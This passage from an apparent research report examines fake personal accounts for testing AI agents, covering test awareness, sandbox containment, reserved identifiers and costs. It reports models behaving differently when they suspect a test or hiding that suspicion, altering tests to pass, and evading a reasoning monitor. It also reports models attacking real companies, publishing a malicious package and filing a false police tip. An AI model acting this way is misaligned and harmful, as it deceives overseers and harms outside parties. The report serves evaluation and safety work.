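Of the 90 agents in the top row, 58 doubted that the people, the world or the data were real, often because of an odd detail. One wondered whether a detail was a meaningful clue or "just a scenario-writing quirk". Six of the nine Qwen agents in this group counted as suspicious only because they had attributed a message or timestamp to the simulation. Checking senders and timestamps could prevent some of these suspicions. But 73 of the 90 were responding to the plot when they reasoned about what the situation was for.

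The choice of model mattered even more. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents, although all seven models worked in the same office with the same messages. A tester therefore can't assume that an account judged realistic once will seem realistic to every later model.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The most direct evidence that noticing invented data changes what agents do comes from experiments that altered a model's reasoning or internal features. Hobbhahn describes work with OpenAI in which removing remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. He also cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Hobbhahn cautions that questions about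 causality remain, and suppressing a feature could affect more than suspicion.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports a correlation in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it was being tested, compared with 39% of the others. An obvious hazard might explain the difference by making a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the "correct" answer, decided that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it.

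Other studies found little or no effect. The more realistic programming audits by Kissane and colleagues didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the tests. In Trilemma, among agents acting for the two colleagues avoiding Bob, 83% of those that suspected a test made false or misleading claims, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness of one. Most of that gap came from differences between models. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

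These null results aren't conclusive. Even the improved programming audits had a win rate of only 32.8%, so Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised most of them as tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure it is being tested. Trilemma included 41 suspicious agents in the relevant roles, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Suspicion can also make an agent more willing to do harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two models by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. One task was to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number. An agent did so, then described its work as an exercise and advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

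In English, at least two such cases of apparent awareness occurred with one model and five with the other, out of 156 tasks each. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this to the design of the simulated tools, but in the Social Security case the awareness seemed to arise independently of the tools. An obviously fake account could therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is, and an agent that mistakes a real system for a fake one could cause actual harm.

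More realistic scenarios also change what a test measures. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 misbehaved less once the auditor stopped using the blunt provocations that had led it to drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, because it often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. Lower suspicion may explain part of the change, but the models were also responding to different requests.

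The evidence suggests that awareness changes some models' behaviour in some tests, but testers can't assume in advance which direction the change will take. They therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as adding ten percentage points to every measured failure rate.

### When suspicion goes unspoken

A more realistic account might only stop an agent from mentioning its suspicions. Hobbhahn worries that any method of reducing evaluation awareness could make it less visible instead of less common.

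An experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues shows that a model may still be able to identify a test when it doesn't mention one. After they applied an earlier version of their repairs, the share of audits in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a test fell from 19% to under 1%. The realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model could still identify the test in 89% of pairs.

Training can also make it unclear why a model behaves well. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied how often OpenAI's o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the test scenario. In a scenario about falsifying logs, the rate fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop mentioning the grader. OpenAI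 was still working on how to tell the two apart.

Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model often said that it recognised a test. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expected that the model had often recognised the test without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Correcting a date in Teresa's calendar doesn't train an agent to hide anything, but testers who try many versions of an account and keep those in which the agent doesn't mention a test may be selecting for silence. They can reduce this risk by using one measure to improve the account and another to check it. For example, they can revise the account until agents stop mentioning a test, then compare the resulting transcripts with real ones.

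The most useful experiment with fake accounts would keep the plot fixed and vary only the person's records. A tester could send the same request for $400 to a sparse version of Teresa's account and to one with years of consistent history. If agents paid more often in the fuller account, suspicion of being tested might explain some of the refusals in the sparse one. But agents might also overlook warning signs among the extra messages, as some models seem to have overlooked temptations in Petri 2.0. To check, the tester could tell the agents in both accounts that they were in a test. The difference in payment rates should then shrink if suspicion caused it, and remain if the extra messages did.

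## What do fake accounts protect, and what do they cost?

If Teresa's agent believes someone posing as Owen and sends him $400, nobody loses money because the accounts are fake. The tester can restore the account to its state before the message arrived and try the next model. Fake accounts also avoid putting anyone's private mail at risk. A real inbox would expose everyone who had ever written to its owner, and many of them would still be identifiable if their names were masked.

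A reset also makes comparisons between models fair. In MYPCBENCH, Jang and colleagues save a snapshot of Michael Scott's desktop after it first starts and restore it before every task. Six models each attempted 184 tasks, so all 1,104 attempts began from the same state. In one task, Michael asks the agent to send a colleague $100 through the payment service Zelle. On a real account, every successful attempt would have cost $100 and changed the balance for the next model.

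However, a fake account contains many email addresses, web links, phone numbers and names of software to install. Even if the tester invented them all, some can match real people or companies. If the sandbox has an open network connection, Teresa's complaint to an invented hotel could reach a real one.

### A fictional company with a real web address

Something similar happened in cybersecurity tests of Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which models got into the systems of real organisations while looking for a piece of text hidden on an invented company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

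In one test, the firm's fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and mistook it for the target. It did this in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

In another test, a made-up setup document told new employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package under that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

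A missing package breaks the rule that everything a record mentions must exist. In a sealed sandbox, the installation would have failed and the flaw would have been minor. On an open network, anyone could claim the unused name, including the agent.

Mythos 5 had considered whether the registry was real and recognised that, if so, publishing the package would be a real attack. It decided that everything was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Its confusion about the date made a real system look like a test. Hobbhahn's team had also found models confused about the date, but in that case the confusion made a test less believable. Better data can't fix Mythos 5's confusion, since a real computer shows the same date, but a tester could at least state the date in the agent's instructions.

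In the third case, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it searched the internet for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's application. Renaming the fictional company and creating the missing package in advance might have prevented the first two cases, but not this one, which didn't involve a coincidence. All three cases depended on the open network, and in all three the prompt set no limits on where the model could search.

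### The September reassessment

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment. It had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The assessment also revised Anthropic's July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

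Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was allowed to attack because it could reach the company and the name matched. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer data about the target might have stopped it.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Edits that made the environment look more real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled a new Anthropic program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. In a test, the program missed this incident because it too treated the environment as simulated.

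Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also acknowledges that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. A fake account with access to live websites could easily present an agent with the same mix, because it combines invented people with real websites.

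Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, lists the rules it now asks outside testers to follow. Three of them would apply equally well to a fake personal account:

- By default, the sandbox has no internet connection except to the model itself, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers confirm that each task is solvable, because agents tend to look for other routes when a target is offline.
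- The prompt states what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim that there is no access.

An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but a false claim gives the agent a reason to treat real websites as fake. In Teresa's account, the instruction could be "only use the apps on this phone". A real user might say this too, so it limits the agent without revealing the test.

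### Practice tasks on live websites

Some tests use the live internet on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude submitted forms or worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says their real-world impact was minimal.

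In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, the model filled in a form on a police website on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

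PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. The tip reported a sighting of someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later, on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

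The witness statement was invented, and the model left the name and contact fields blank, so the tip exposed nobody's personal data. But invented data protect only the people whose real data a tester would otherwise have used, so they don't protect the person who receives a false report.

Copies of real websites can fail in a way that resembles the July incidents. An unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, which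 never processed them.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. One drawback is that live websites have layouts and errors that a copy may lack. This matters less for testing personal assistants. Jang and colleagues point out that tests on the live web avoid sites that need a login or personal information, which are the sites an assistant would use most.

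### Names and numbers that belong to nobody

*Reserved identifiers* are a safeguard that works even when the network is open. They are domains, phone numbers or ID numbers that a standard or an authority has set aside so that they never belong to anyone.

| Type | Safe values | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Web and email domains | Anything ending in .example or .test | Easy to recognise |
| US phone numbers | 555-0100 to 555-0199 in any area code | Only 100 per area code |
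| US Social Security numbers | Numbers from 900 upwards, with the middle two digits below 50 | Some forms reject them |
| People, companies, streets and software packages | No general reserved list | The tester has to check each name |

RFC 2606, an internet standards document from 1999, reserves these domain endings. No public website or mailbox can use them, so a message that escapes from the sandbox can't reach anyone. Owen's number could be 614-555-0142, which has a Columbus area code and can't ring anyone's phone. Other 555 numbers aren't necessarily safe.

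Social Security numbers need more care. The Social Security Administration doesn't issue numbers that start with 9, but the IRS gives similar-looking numbers that start with 9 to people who pay US taxes and can't get a Social Security number. The middle two digits of those numbers are currently 50 or above, so a generator that picks any number starting with 9 could produce one that belongs to a real person.

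ProfileFoundry puts all its email addresses under profilefoundry.example. Selvam and Ghosh adopted this domain after a prototype used a common pattern, a first and last name at a public email provider. Some of those addresses could match ones in collections of hacked accounts, even though the program hadn't copied anyone's. Not all of ProfileFoundry's phone numbers, postal addresses and government IDs are protected against such matches, and Selvam and Ghosh warn users not to use them to contact anyone.

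### Checking invented people against real ones

Since nobody has reserved any personal names, Selvam and Ghosh also checked their 100,000 invented adults against well-known people. They took 683,897 people from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, who have known birth dates and at least five linked pages on Wikipedia or its sister sites. Then they looked for invented people who had the same name as one of these people and the same birth year or birth city.

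They stored the real people in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that isn't there. They set the false alarm rate to about one in 10,000 lookups, so two lookups for each of 100,000 fake people would give about 20 false alarms. The check produced 342 flags, so most of them probably come from fake people who happen to match real ones. A tester could give the flagged people new names.

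No such check is possible for ordinary people because there is no complete public register to compare against, and Selvam and Ghosh point out that building one would create its own privacy risks. But their data allow a rough estimate of how often coincidences occur. Seven of the 100,000 people repeat another's name and date of birth. Since 100,000 people form about 5 billion pairs, the chance of a match is roughly 1 in 700 million per pair. The United States has around 270 million adults, so an invented person would have about a one-in-three chance of sharing a name and date of birth with at least one of them.

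This assumes that real names are spread like the invented ones. Matches are rarer because the dataset mixes eight countries, but it may also draw on fewer names, which would make matches more common. Either way, a tester who invents 100 people should expect some to have real namesakes.

A shared name does little harm unless an agent can act on it, for example by searching the web for Teresa Volk, finding a real person with that name and writing to her about a hotel refund.

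### Choosing between safe and lifelike names

Reserved names are safe, but .example appears in so many manuals in models' training data that an inbox in which every sender uses it may look like a test. Invented names look more natural but may belong to someone. The table compares four ways to name the website of Brackett House, Teresa's hotel.

| Website name | What an agent could reach if the network were open | How it looks |
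|---|---|---|
| Ends in .example | Nothing | Artificial |
| Ends in .com, with no check | Possibly a real business | Ordinary |
| Ends in .com, and the tester has bought it | A page the tester controls | Ordinary |
| Ends in .com, and the sandbox looks it up internally | Possibly a real business, if the internal lookup fails | Ordinary |

The last option is a good compromise. Normally, a computer asks a name server on the internet where to find a website. A sandbox can run its own name server, which sends the agent to a simulated hotel website. The agent sees an ordinary address, and the tester doesn't have to buy anything.

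The simulation still needs a sealed network. If the simulated hotel crashed and the agent could use an outside name server, the same address might lead to a real hotel. Something similar happened in the July case, when Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and found a real one with the same name. The internal name server should also return "not found" for every name that isn't on its list, and never forward the query.

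Browsers check that a recognised organisation, called a certificate authority, has vouched for each encrypted website. A sandbox usually has to vouch for its own websites, and a careful agent may notice this. Mythos 5 treated genuine certificate authorities as a sign of staging because they were unfamiliar.

Buying the domain names also works on a small scale. At about $12 a year each, registering domains for all 201 invented companies, bands and other entities in SentinelBench would cost around $2,400 a year. If the tester stopped paying, someone else could buy the names while the dataset was still in use. Buying domains wouldn't have helped with the missing Python package, because someone would have had to claim that name on PyPI.

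Jang and colleagues give their apps joke names, such as HooliMail for Gmail and Gringotts for Chase, but their grocery app includes real chains such as Wegmans and Trader Joe's. Using a real shop's name is fairly safe if the sandbox supplies the shop and blocks everything else. The joke names avoid confusion with the real services, though an agent may also infer from them that the desktop isn't a real person's.

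ProfileFoundry leaves this choice to its users. Selvam and Ghosh allow for tests that need ordinary email domains, but say anyone who replaces the reserved domains has to run a new check. A sensible default is to keep the reserved domains unless a test depends on the account looking real, and in that case to use internal lookups on a network from which the tester has just tried and failed to reach the internet.

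### What 100 worlds would cost

A simulated world consists of one person's accounts and everyone who appears in them. Each world in Gaia2 contains 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, so 100 worlds of average size would contain about 60 million.

A model writes more than the tester keeps, because it also produces reasoning and rejected drafts. Suppose it writes four tokens and reads ten for every one that ends up in an account. At $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read, a plausible price for a strong model, the text would cost:

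(240 million × $25 + 600 million × $5) ÷ 1 million = $9,000

That is $90 per world, but human labour costs far more. In MYPCBENCH, at least two of its researchers reviewed each task by carrying it out on the live desktop. They confirmed that everyone and everything the task named existed, that the answer could be found on the desktop, that a grader could check each criterion from a screenshot, and that the task didn't duplicate another.

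The next table applies that standard to 20 tasks in each of the 100 worlds. It assumes a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs 30 minutes per task.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | 60 million tokens kept | $9,000 |
| Reading a 5% sample | 150 hours | $9,000 |
| Two reviews of every task | 2,000 hours | $120,000 |
| Building the apps and the generator | Two engineers for three months, at $15,000 each per month | $90,000 |
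| **Total** | | **$228,000** |

The text accounts for 4% of the total. Even if tokens cost ten times as much, its share would be less than a third. The engineering figure is the least certain, because a team could reuse an open environment such as MYPCBENCH or might need much longer to build its own. Jang and colleagues used coding agents to build their 17 apps and draft the tasks, so they checked both by hand.

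Agents could do much of the reviewing too. For instance, an agent could attempt every task first, and people could then check only those where its result differed from the answer key. This might cut the largest cost considerably. But if the agent made the same mistake as the model that wrote the data, the error would go unnoticed. People found faults in a quarter of iOSWorld's draft tasks, so dropping human review entirely would be risky.

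Running the tests also costs money. In MYPCBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 46.5 steps per task and was given up to 20 recent screenshots at each step. That comes to about 740 images per task. At 1,200 tokens per image and the same prices, they would cost about $4.40 per task, or nearly $9,000 for all 2,000 tasks. Testing one model once would cost about as much as writing all 100 worlds, although discounts for repeated input could reduce this.

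### Dates and names that go stale

A fake account also needs maintenance. Suppose the question is whether Brackett House has paid Teresa back. On the evening of Thursday 22 October, the right answer is no, because the money hasn't arrived. If the sandbox uses the real date and someone runs the test in December, the right answer is yes, and the answer key is wrong.

Several features of MYPCBENCH depend on the date. Its restaurant app offers 4,128 reservation slots spread over 31 dates, and one task asks how much Michael sent through Zelle in the last two complete calendar months. If the desktop's clock followed the real date, the restaurants would have no open slots left within weeks, and those two months would soon contain no payments.

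The simplest solution is to freeze the clock at the start of every attempt. The account stays correct but gets older, and an agent with access to the real date may detect the mismatch. Eon's generator can instead move the whole history forward, which keeps the account current. But seasonal references can end up in the wrong month, as they do in the adapted Enron mail, so someone has to check the messages or have a model rewrite them.

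A company or software package name that nobody uses today may belong to someone next year, so the tester should repeat the checks for real names before each major round of testing. This is particularly important if the dataset is public, because anyone can then read the list of unused names and register them.

Repairs can also break tasks. Rechecking 10% of the 2,000 tasks twice a year, with one reviewer per task, would take 200 hours and cost $12,000 a year at the same rates.

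### How deep an account does each test need?

Many tests don't need a world of 600,000 tokens. The right size depends on what the agent could get wrong.

A *prompt-injection* test checks whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. The agent needs an ordinary reason to open the message and a tool that could do damage, such as a payment app. The inbox also needs enough other mail that the attack doesn't stand out. Around 100 short records should often be enough. If the attacker poses as Owen, the account must also contain evidence that would reveal the impersonation, such as Owen's real number and earlier payments to Owen, but this adds only a handful of records.

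A privacy test checks whether an agent gives personal information to someone who shouldn't have it. It depends more on the range of people and secrets than on the length of the history. For example, Teresa's sister might know about a medical appointment that Teresa's landlord shouldn't hear about. The list of who learned each fact helps find generated emails in which someone mentions something they couldn't know. It can also help grade the agent, since telling the sister about the appointment again reveals nothing new.

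Each secret should include an unusual detail, such as an appointment at 7:25, so a program can search for it in the agent's outgoing messages. Researchers who study what models memorise plant unique strings, called canaries, for a similar reason. The tester also has to make sure the secret doesn't appear by accident in small talk or a newsletter, which is harder in a large account.

Years of consistent fake history are most justified in misconduct tests, which check whether an agent would deceive its user, hide evidence or break rules to finish a task. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. This justification holds only if the test's plot is already plausible.

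It also needs the strongest containment, because an agent willing to break rules is the most likely to test the sandbox's limits. Reserved names would be safest if the agent got out, but they may make it suspicious, so the tester has to rely on the sealed network instead.

Even then, the result can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation of part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from these figures.

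The next table gives plausible sizes for the three tests. Its figures are based on 300 tokens per record, the same prices as before, and a human reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Test | Records | Text cost | Time to read everything | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | $4.50 | 1.5 hours | Reserved |
| Privacy | 500 | $22.50 | 7.5 hours | Reserved, or internal lookups |
| Misconduct | 2,000 | $90 | 30 hours | Internal lookups |

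If a team built 80 accounts to test for prompt injection, 15 for privacy and five for misconduct, reading every record would take about 380 hours and cost around $23,000. Reading all the text in 100 full-sized worlds would take 3,000 hours and cost $180,000.
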